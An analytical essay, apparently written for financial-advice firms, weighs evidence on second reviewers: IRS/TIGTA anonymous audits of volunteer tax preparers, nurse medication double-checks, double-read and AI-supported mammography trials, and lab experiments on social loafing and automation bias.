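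Most of the mistakes would have hurt the taxpayer. Eleven people would have missed refunds totalling $3,589, five would have owed a total of $1,088 too much, and only three would have gained. People who miss a deduction may never find out, as TIGTA noted the year before, so a site can't expect complaints to reveal these errors.

### What the site's reviewers missed

Nobody had reviewed 4 of the 19 wrong returns. The other 15 had passed a quality review and were still wrong.

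TIGTA found that for 16 of the 19 returns, the quality reviewer had not gone through the whole intake form. For 12, the reviewer had not involved the auditor posing as the taxpayer. These counts probably include the four returns that nobody reviewed. Even so, reviewers must have skipped part of the form for at least 12 of the 15 reviewed returns, and left out the auditor for at least 8.

TIGTA concluded that volunteers would have avoided or detected most of the errors if they had followed the guidelines. That is plausible, especially for the missed deductions, which TIGTA blamed on volunteers who had not read the whole form. But TIGTA didn't report how often reviewers had skipped the same steps on the 20 correct returns. If reviewers skipped them just as often on those returns, the skipped steps would explain much less about the errors.

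The missing numbers can be worked out for one step, the review. Sites failed to review 7 of the 39 returns, and 4 of those 7 were wrong. Of the 32 returns that somebody reviewed, 15 were wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 15 | 17 | 47% |
| Not reviewed | 4 | 3 | 57% |

If the reviewed and unreviewed returns started with the same error rate, the reviewers lowered it from 57% to 47%, catching about 18% of the errors. But seven unreviewed returns are far too few to support that figure. Four wrong out of seven is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 18% to 90%, so the reviewers may have caught none of the errors or a large majority of them.

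Whether preparers had fully used the intake form seemed to matter more in 2013. When they had not, 12 of 15 returns were wrong, compared with 7 of 24 when they had. But in 2012 the error rates hardly differed, at 5 of 9 returns without full use and 15 of 30 with it.

### Why the two measures disagree

The 2025 sample and the 2013 visits are twelve years apart, and the programme may have improved in between. However, the IRS used both methods in several earlier years:

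| Tax season | IRS sample | IRS anonymous visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 92% of 337 returns | 60% of 53 |
| 2013 | 91% of 323 | 49% of 43 |
| 2014 | 92% of 302 | 66% of 41 |
| 2015 | 94% of 298 | 70% of 10 |

The sample always gave a much higher figure than the anonymous visits, so the difference in years can't explain the gap. In 2012 to 2014, the gap is too big to be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is probably that a fact nobody asks about isn't recorded in the file. Suppose the teacher's aide leaves the question about school supplies blank and the preparer doesn't raise it. Neither the form nor the return mentions supplies, so an analyst who compares the two finds that they match. An auditor who invented the teacher's aide knows about the $350. A second reader of the same papers would not discover the omission, just as one would not discover the debts and attitudes to risk missing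 from pension files. TIGTA re-examined the documents for 44 of the returns that analysts had reviewed in 2015 and judged 42 of them correct. That suggests the analysts read the files competently, but TIGTA was working from the same papers.

Missing facts can't explain every error, though. TIGTA's account implies that some of the omitted deductions could be found on the intake form, and an IRS analyst who read the whole form should have caught those.

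The volunteers also knew when an IRS analyst was on site, and TIGTA's *Ensuring the Quality Review Process Is Consistently Followed Remains a Problem* (2012) argued that this would make them more careful than usual. IRS officials replied that they had removed or minimised the bias by no longer announcing visits in advance, and that analysts introduced themselves briefly and immediately reviewed the next available return. TIGTA was not persuaded, because the volunteers still knew the analysts were there. The IRS could test for this bias by comparing the first return reviewed at each site, which a volunteer may have finished before the analyst arrived, with the third.

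Other differences make the results of the visits look worse than those of the programme as a whole. The IRS deliberately included sites that had broken its rules before and sites testing whether volunteers could prepare more returns for the self-employed. TIGTA did not target sites with past violations, but it chose sites near big cities that were convenient for its auditors, and it warned that its results do not apply to the whole programme. The IRS does not use its own visits to measure accuracy and treats the random sample as the only valid estimate.

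The invented taxpayers' returns may also have been harder than average. One of TIGTA's three taxpayers had a dependent child and another had a child who might look like a dependent, while 78% of the returns volunteers prepared in 2013 had no dependents. Each scenario also had several items that volunteers could get wrong, and one mistake was enough to fail the return. Across all topics, volunteers handled about 87% of the items correctly but got only half of the returns completely right. A return with one wage form and no deductions would give them fewer chances to make a mistake.

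We therefore can't conclude that half of all volunteer-prepared returns contain errors. I think we also shouldn't accept 96% as the share that are right for the taxpayer, since the sample can't detect some of the errors that the visits found. The IRS could narrow the gap by having its analysts interview some of the sampled taxpayers again before they sign, and count the facts that the first interview missed.

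### Planted cases and the catch rate

The visits are planted cases, in which the tester made up the facts and so knows the right answer. But a visit tests the preparer and the reviewer together. If the final return is correct, either the preparer got it right or the reviewer corrected it, and TIGTA did not report which.

To measure the reviewer's catch rate, auditors need the preparer's draft from before the review. Suppose they make 60 visits and obtain every draft. If 30 drafts are wrong and reviewers correct 12 of them, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 59%. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 wrong drafts, or about 740 visits at the same error rate. Auditors can use the 30 correct drafts to measure how often reviewers make false objections, such as deleting a deduction the taxpayer was entitled to.

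A cheaper method is to give reviewers finished returns that contain known errors, so that every case tests the reviewer. Someone should still play the taxpayer, because otherwise the test will leave out errors that the reviewer could find only by asking questions.

Planted cases become unreliable once people recognise them. By 2010 the volunteers recognised TIGTA's scenarios and had noticed that it favoured busy sites. The IRS also knew about the visits, and its employees were on site to do their own checks afterwards. That year 90% of the returns prepared for TIGTA's auditors were correct, up from 59% in 2009. For 2011 TIGTA wrote new scenarios, changed how it chose sites and stopped telling the IRS which ones it would visit, and the rate fell to 39%. The new scenarios included more self-employment income and may have been harder, so the drop can't all be attributed to secrecy. Still, anyone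 relying on the 2010 figure would have thought the programme had nearly solved its problem with errors.

Even when auditors invent the taxpayer's facts, the accuracy rate depends on what they count as an error. In 2012 TIGTA's accuracy rate was 49%, or 19 correct returns out of 39. TIGTA had expected volunteers to warn the self-employed taxpayer that the IRS might later send a bill for a penalty. None of the 13 volunteers who met this taxpayer followed all the guidance on the penalty, but TIGTA counted an error only for the three who wrongly calculated it and put it on the return. If it had counted all 13 as errors, the rate would have been 33%. It also chose not to count three returns on which volunteers refused a deduction or credit because the auditor had no receipts, although the IRS did not require any.

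TIGTA still makes unannounced visits, and made 91 to the IRS's own walk-in centres during the 2025 tax season (TIGTA, 2026). Its staff asked employees one of three set tax questions, such as what to do when a new husband or wife has old debts. Security guards refused them entry nine times, and two centres had closed unexpectedly (CPA Practice Advisor, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). These visits tested IRS employees' answers, so they provide no new evidence on how well volunteers review each other's returns.

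## Hospitals: double-checked medicines and twice-read mammograms

Medical researchers have compared one checker with two, sometimes assigning people at random to work alone or with a second checker. There appears to be no similar study of financial advice. Medical researchers can also establish the right answer more easily, because they can plant an error themselves or wait for a biopsy to show whether a patient has cancer.

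When a nurse asks a colleague to confirm a dose of medicine, the colleague usually hears the expected answer first. In some screening programmes, by contrast, the second radiologist to read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) does not see the first radiologist's opinion.

### One nurse or two

Hospitals around the world have a second nurse check some medicines before a patient receives them. In England, regulations require this only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations, according to *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026), but hospitals use it more widely.

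Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested double-checking with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses looking after a simulated patient. Twenty-two pairs had to give midazolam, a sedative that hospital policy let one nurse check alone. The other 21 had to give insulin, which two nurses had to check. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a vial of the wrong drug.

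| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of success in two groups. With a double check, 7 pairs found the wrong dose and 14 missed it, so the odds were 0.5. With a single check, 2 pairs found it and 20 missed it, so the odds were 0.1. The odds ratio was therefore 5, but the groups were so small that the true ratio could be anything from slightly below 1, where 1 means no benefit, to nearly 28. For the wrong drug, the range starts at 1.0, so the benefit is only just distinguishable from chance.

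The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be warier of insulin than of midazolam regardless of policy. But 4 of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would make the difference look smaller. Even with two nurses checking, two in three pairs missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, so a second person can also stop the first from catching an error.

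### Double checks on children's wards

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney. The observers, who did not see the patients' medication charts, recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the charts.

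Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses separately, without giving each other any details, and included a flow chart of who did what. The nurses checked separately for 36 doses (1.0%). For another 3,296 (92.5%), one nurse told the other what to expect in at least one step. The remaining 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none. A hospital that counted completed checks would have reported about 94% compliance, because a signature looks the same however the nurse did the check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also notes that records of these checks don't show how they were done.

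| | Required, not completed | Required, completed | Optional, not done | Optional, done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 231 | 3,332 | 1,161 | 416 |
| Doses with at least one error | 42% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Errors per 100 doses | 71 | 72 | 37 | 29 |

The error rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy except wrong timing. They rated most of the faulty doses as posing a minor risk at most.

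Where policy required a double check, completing it made little difference. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. If both groups of doses started out equally likely to be wrong, the second nurses caught between none and about a quarter of the wrong doses. Westbrook and colleagues concluded that these checks gave no additional safety benefit, which is a slightly stronger claim than the interval supports. Nurses may have skipped the check on doses they found easy, which would hide some of its benefit.

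When the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses asked a colleague to check, and the 95% interval excludes zero benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. They may have picked the doses they were unsure about, where a colleague's help is most useful. But nurses also asked more often when they were not doing several tasks at once, so some of the difference may come from calmer conditions that the adjustment did not fully account for.

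Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting time spent looking for a colleague.

### Telling the second nurse the answer

A second nurse who hears the expected answer tends to see that answer, and may stop looking once the first details seem right, according to *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the US.

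Knowing the first nurse's answer also changes what the second nurse checks. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and should get 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram, or 180 mg. The liquid contains 120 mg in 5 ml, so the correct dose is 7.5 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, works out 315 mg and draws up 13.1 ml. If the second nurse hears "315 mg, so 13.1 ml", they can confirm the conversion and the amount in the syringe without noticing the wrong weight, and the child still gets far too much. A second nurse who starts from the chart gets 7.5 ml, which doesn't match the first nurse's answer.

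In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses found both planted errors more often when they checked independently than when one told the other what to expect. However, the researchers did not randomly assign pairs to the two methods. On the Sydney wards, independent checks were too rare for anyone to measure their effect.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a later trial in which her team directly tested independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in 41 pairs. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The team planted errors, which gave the nurses 640 chances to catch one.

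| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Two nurses who each miss 33.7% of errors would together miss 11.4% if their misses were independent. The pairs missed 22.3%, so their misses were not independent, even though the nurses were kept from sharing their answers. The second nurse missed about 66% of the errors the first had missed, almost exactly the 67% that Swain and Guttmann's formula gives for high dependence.

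Social loafing may be part of the reason. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of a pair. A double check didn't help them overall. The share of errors caught fell from 73% to 67%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Pairs of nurses caught more errors than a nurse working alone, but took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs, which seems to contradict the table. The 10% apparently compares what a nurse caught alone with what the same nurse caught as first checker, excluding the partner's catches.

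### Catch rates for different kinds of error

ISMP lists several studies of double checks, with catch rates from 15% to 100%. In one, researchers planted errors in medication carts and pharmacy orders, and the checkers caught 95% of them. In another, second nurses using a general checklist caught 15% of medicines meant for the wrong patient, compared with 80% when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

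According to ISMP, whether a second check catches an error depends partly on where the error comes from. Some errors arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic. An independent check works well for these because a colleague who repeats the sum is unlikely to make the same slip. Other errors come from the surroundings, such as two drugs with nearly identical labels, which will mislead the second nurse for the same reason they misled the first.

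The catch rate also depends on which steps the second person examines. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with opioid medicines, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of the time. In a British children's hospital, researchers observed 2,000 doses and found that nurses followed most double-check steps at least 90% of the time but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A second person working alone from the chart would be most useful for that calculation.

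But checking the right step isn't always enough. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error together and didn't notice it.

ISMP uses the 95% figure to argue that an independent double check could reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. That calculation is valid for errors like the ones planted in the pharmacy study. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, two nurses caught the wrong-dose error 33% of the time, and at that detection rate a 10% error rate would fall only to 6.7%.

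### Thirteen studies and a dispute

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies published up to October 2018. It rated three as good quality, and only two of those compared double checks with single ones. One was the trial by Douglass and colleagues. The other was a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, in which the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. The Finnish nurses weren't randomly assigned to single or double checks, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

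The weaker studies show that the method of counting errors can easily distort the result. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors by nurses who did not. Nurses probably reported only some of their errors, which would make double-checking look better than it was. The apparent benefit was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

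An Australian trial published in 1992 counted errors in 129,234 doses from charts and voluntary incident reports. It found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, a reduction of 29%. On the Sydney wards, where observers stood beside the nurses, there were about 710 errors per 1,000 doses when nurses did not complete a required double check. The two studies differed in their patients, medicines and definitions, but the reports must also have missed a great many errors.

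Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, an article in a trade publication on patient safety, objects that both of the good comparisons favoured double checks. The disagreement is mainly about how to read the trial by Douglass and colleagues. Koyama and colleagues count it as showing no significant association, which is true for the wrong-dose error. The article points to the wrong-vial error, which every double-checking pair caught. With 43 pairs, the trial is not strong evidence on either reading.

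Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. That is reassuring, but a before-and-after comparison can miss a small rise in rare, serious errors. A better trial is under way in England as part of a five-year programme to develop a safe single check (Halligan, 2025). Groups of staff or wards will switch to single checking at different times, so those that have not yet switched serve as the comparison.

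### A second radiologist

Breast screening radiologists look for signs of cancer in women who have no symptoms. If they see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy. The standard in Europe is that two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements, while in the United States one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

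*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what a second radiologist added across 99,013 screening examinations when reading without seeing the first one's assessment.

| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |
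| Biopsies | 1,128 | 1,372 | 244 |

The second reader found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%, but also recalled 530 more women who didn't have cancer. Of the extra biopsies, 162 found no cancer. The first reader recalled about four healthy women for each cancer found, and the second recalled between six and seven for each additional cancer.

The second reader rarely made false objections, which here means recalling healthy women. Of about 96,000 women whom the first reader had cleared, the second wrongly recalled 0.55%. But 87% of the second reader's additional recalls were false, because very few of the cleared women had cancer. A second reading still seems worthwhile to many health systems because most false alarms end after some tests and a period of worry, while a missed cancer keeps growing.

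These figures don't give the second reader's catch rate, because they leave out cancers that both readers missed. Many of those are later diagnosed as interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram but before the next screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double-read screening in Germany found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If the two readers in the table together also found 70%, about 1,000 of the women had cancer. The first reader would have missed about 380 of them, and the second would have caught 82 of those, or roughly 22%.

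On these assumptions, the first reader would have found 62% of all the cancers. The second reader's figure of 22% could be lower even if both readers were equally skilled, because some interval cancers grow after the mammogram and others do not show up on it.

### Blind readings and settling disagreements

Some second readings are not blind. British reporting systems let second readers look up the first reader's opinion, so a programme can describe its readings as blind when some were not.

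The evidence on blinding is mixed. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women and found more cancers. But in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers recalled fewer women when blinded (4.73%) than when not (5.18%).

The first readers' recall rate in that study was also 0.26 points lower when the second reader was going to read blind. Blinding could not have influenced the first readers, because the second opinion did not exist yet, so the centres or periods with blind reading must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the women they screened. Subtracting the first readers' fall from the second readers' leaves about 0.19 points that blinding might explain. Recall rates alone also can't show whether the second readers recalled fewer women because they avoided false alarms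 or because they missed cancers.

A programme also needs a rule for when its readers disagree. The table shows how much the rule matters for two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors, reject 5% of sound cases and make independent mistakes.

| Rule | Errors caught | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 60% | 5% |
| Reject if either reviewer objects | 84% | 9.8% |
| Reject only if both object | 36% | 0.3% |
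| A third, equally good reviewer settles disagreements | 65% | 0.7% |

Acting on an objection from either reviewer catches the most errors but also produces the most false objections. Having a third reviewer settle disagreements misses many of the extra errors but removes nearly all the false objections. In real programmes the third reader may do better than this, because disputed cases get more attention and are sometimes discussed. In Germany, for example, a consensus conference may follow two independent readings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

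*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that, with blind reading, the first readers wanted to recall 5.09% of women and the second readers 4.73%. After a third reader settled the disagreements, the programme recalled only 3.96%. Earlier research suggests that this step leads to few missed cancers.

### The MASAI trial

A second radiologist spends most of the time rereading mammograms from women without breast cancer. In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers tested whether AI could be used to select the mammograms that need a second reading, randomly assigning 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

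The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists while they read. Roughly 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 110 readings per 100 women, compared with 200 in standard practice. This 45% reduction is close to the 44.2% that the trial reported.

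The researchers published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading. The difference just missed statistical significance. The recall rates were 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% with standard reading, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

Across all 105,915 women, the cancer detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False alarms did not increase significantly. The programme therefore found more cancers with a little over half the readings.

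The number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings, is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. If the extra tumours found with AI support were all harmless, just as many dangerous ones would still appear before the next screening.

In the latest analysis, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the trial to show only that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also reports a statistically significant 6.7% increase in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. Specificity, the share of healthy women screening correctly clears, was 98.5%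 in both groups. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding early.

MASAI compared two radiologists with one radiologist who had an AI score and other AI support, so it does not show that one radiologist alone is as good as two. The AI may help because it makes different mistakes from the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested versions of the AI on old mammograms from women whose cancers were found either at screening or afterwards (interval cancers). The version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. It gave a high-risk rating to many cancers that the radiologists had missed, but it would also have sent about one in eight of the cancers they had found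 to a single reader.

The MASAI radiologists could see the AI's output, which can mislead them when it is wrong. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* discusses this bias. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided it by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists until a consensus conference. One radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

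### From hospitals to financial advice

The nursing studies suggest changing the order in which a reviewer reads the file. A second adviser could read the client's circumstances first, write down their own recommendation, and only then open the original one. They could also recalculate charges from the product documents, just as the second nurse in the dosing example starts from the chart. This takes longer, and the 2026 trial suggests it may help experienced reviewers more than new ones.

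Specific prompts should also help with checking facts. "Check the client's details" resembles the general checklist with the 15% catch rate, while "Write down the surrender charge from the old contract" is closer to the one with the 80% catch rate. A prompt is less useful for judging whether a client can tolerate an investment loss, because no document contains the answer.

Firms could also copy the use of a third reader to settle disagreements. If the adviser can argue until the reviewer gives in, the more stubborn person decides. A third adviser who sees both opinions without knowing who wrote which could decide the case on its merits.

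However, both radiologists look at the same X-ray, which neither of them made. No change of procedure can give a reviewer of advice this advantage. The reviewer of a pension transfer, for example, usually has only the adviser's notes.

Radiologists can also find out whether they were right. A biopsy usually shows soon after a recall whether the patient has cancer, and many missed cancers appear within a few years. Pension advice takes longer to test, because a client who leaves a scheme at 55 may live to 90. Even then, the outcome can't show whether the advice was suitable. A reckless transfer can turn out well if markets rise, and a sensible decision to stay can look like a financial mistake if the client dies early, so someone has to judge the advice itself.

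False objections are especially hard to count in financial advice. A healthy woman whom a radiologist recalls after a mammogram usually learns that she is healthy, but if an adviser withdraws a sound recommendation because a reviewer objected, the client and the reviewer may never find out that it was sound.

A large firm could still run a trial like those in medicine. It could randomly assign draft recommendations to one reviewer or two, then have a panel judge the final versions without knowing how many reviewers each had. If the second reviewer cut unsuitable advice from 20% to 15%, the trial would need about 900 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The panel would have to interview the clients as well as read the files.

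## Laboratory experiments on sharing a check with another person or a machine

The hospital trials measured how many errors one or two nurses caught, but not how hard each nurse tried. In the laboratory, psychologists can measure effort more directly by recording how much of an image someone inspects, how long the inspection takes, and whether a person watching a machine opens the readings needed to check it. In some of these experiments, people checked less when a partner shared the job, but not in others. Much seems to depend on what each person knows about the other's work and whether anyone will see how well each of them did individually.

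### Why people may try less hard on a shared task

In 1913 the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling a rope together produced less force than the sum of their separate pulls. He blamed poor coordination. Six decades later, Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people and told some of them that others were pulling on the same rope, when nobody was. Schimmel and Daniel report in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* that these people pulled less hard than those who believed they were alone. They had nobody to coordinate with, so the loss must have come from lower motivation, an effect called social loafing.

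Karau and Williams's 1993 collective effort model explains why motivation might fall. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* lists its three parts as expectancy, instrumentality and value. For someone reviewing a pension recommendation, expectancy is the belief that reading more closely will turn up more errors. Instrumentality is the belief that finding them will change the outcome, which is doubtful if a colleague would have found them anyway. Value is how much the reviewer cares about the outcome, including any credit or blame. If any of the three is low, the reviewer has little reason to make the effort.

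Instrumentality can fall simply because the first checker is good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the first checker corrects 60% of them, 20 errors remain, and a perfect second checker finds one in every 50 files. If the first checker corrects 95%, only two or three remain, and the second checker finds one in about every 400 files.

Diffusion of responsibility concerns how answerable people feel, while social loafing concerns how much effort they make. A reviewer may think the adviser is mainly to blame for any mistake and still read every page, or feel fully responsible and yet read less closely than they would alone. Experimenters therefore have to measure the two separately. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), for example, participants imagined approving loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then rated their own responsibility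 for a bad outcome from 0 to 100. That rating is evidence about diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone would read a loan application.

### Two people watching one machine

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared pairs with individuals monitoring an automated system. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, flew four simulated flights on a computer. The pilot kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. An automated aid announced these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. Everyone knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. In the pairs, a co-pilot helped watch the display while working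 through 75 multiplication problems.

On average, participants overlooked 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid had missed and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each overlooked 31% of events independently, together they would overlook about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, a benefit that large would very probably have shown up in the results.

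Nobody recorded how often each person looked at the gauges, so the experiment doesn't establish that the pairs were loafing. The multiplication problems may have taken up the co-pilot's attention. The co-pilot also could not press the buttons, so anything they noticed helped only if they told the pilot in time.

Skitka and her colleagues also found that telling people they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. People whose training explained how users come to rely too heavily on such aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many events.

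Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured checking directly. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. To check a diagnosis, they had to open two readings. Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner behind a partition and were told that only the pair's joint result would count.

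People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs together covered 125, counting each diagnosis that at least one partner checked. This was not significantly more than people working alone covered, and the researchers concluded that loafing could cancel out the benefit of a second person.

But the experiment was too small to establish that. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about 6 fewer checks by pairs than by one person to 31 more. Two people who each checked as often as those working alone, and chose their checks independently, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, or 25 more than one person, which is within that interval. The evidence that each partner checked less than a person working alone is stronger, and that gap widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people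 with a partner slightly less.

The participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how far they agreed that they alone were responsible for the monitoring. The median was 4 for those working alone and 1.5 for those with a partner. People with a partner checked less, although the two groups reported similar motivation.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) has the most useful comparison. In two experiments, people again monitored and checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some pairs expected to be evaluated only as a team, and the others expected individual feedback after the experiment.

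Participants working in pairs who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Together, two such partners did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

Even if each partner finds 25% fewer failures, the pair would normally still find more than one person working alone. For example, if a person alone finds 60% of failures, each partner finds 45%, and together they find about 70% if their misses are independent. The pair loses its advantage only if one person alone would have found about 89% or more, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. The partners may therefore have missed the same failures in addition to trying less hard.

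Adding more people could make a team less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation from Sagan's 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites. If each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a team of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but a larger team eventually does worse. For example, suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors, and each extra colleague lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points. If their misses are independent, two or three reviewers catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

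### One check after another

Reviewers of financial advice usually work after the author has finished, so experiments in which people check one after another are closer to their situation. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes several earlier ones. In one, published by Conte and Jacobs in 1997, people checked a document for errors after someone else had checked it. When the first checker was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable.

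In 2022 Cymek and Manzey published two experiments in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In the blind version, each partner knew that the other would check the same chemicals, but the second checker did not see the first checker's verdicts. Neither partner checked less than people working alone.

In the non-blind version, the second checker saw the first checker's verdicts, which were almost always right. First checkers knew their partner could judge their work, and they made as much effort as people working alone. Second checkers checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did. They did not put the effort they saved into the other task, for which only they were responsible. This counts against the idea that they were sensibly using their time elsewhere. In both versions, the pair still found more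 defects than one person.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched for the letter E in images that resembled mammograms, with the letter F as a distraction. Each image was blurry except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long. They searched 320 images in four blocks, with nine targets in each block. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long.

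Sixty people took part in the blind experiment and 57 in the other. In the latter, second checkers saw marks on the images that were presented as their partner's. Cymek had scripted these marks to show every target in the first three blocks and none in the fourth, so only the fourth block could measure how many targets the second checkers found themselves.

| | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
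|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found, of 9 per block | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Not blind: targets found, of 9 in last block | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Not blind: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Not blind: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the blind experiment, people in pairs searched as long and as widely as people working alone. One person found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people each had a 40% chance of finding a target independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

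When the check was not blind, second checkers spent significantly less time than first checkers, but not significantly less than people working alone. First checkers took longer than people working alone, but the difference narrowly missed significance. If that difference is real, some of the benefit of a second check comes from the first person taking more care because a colleague will see the result.

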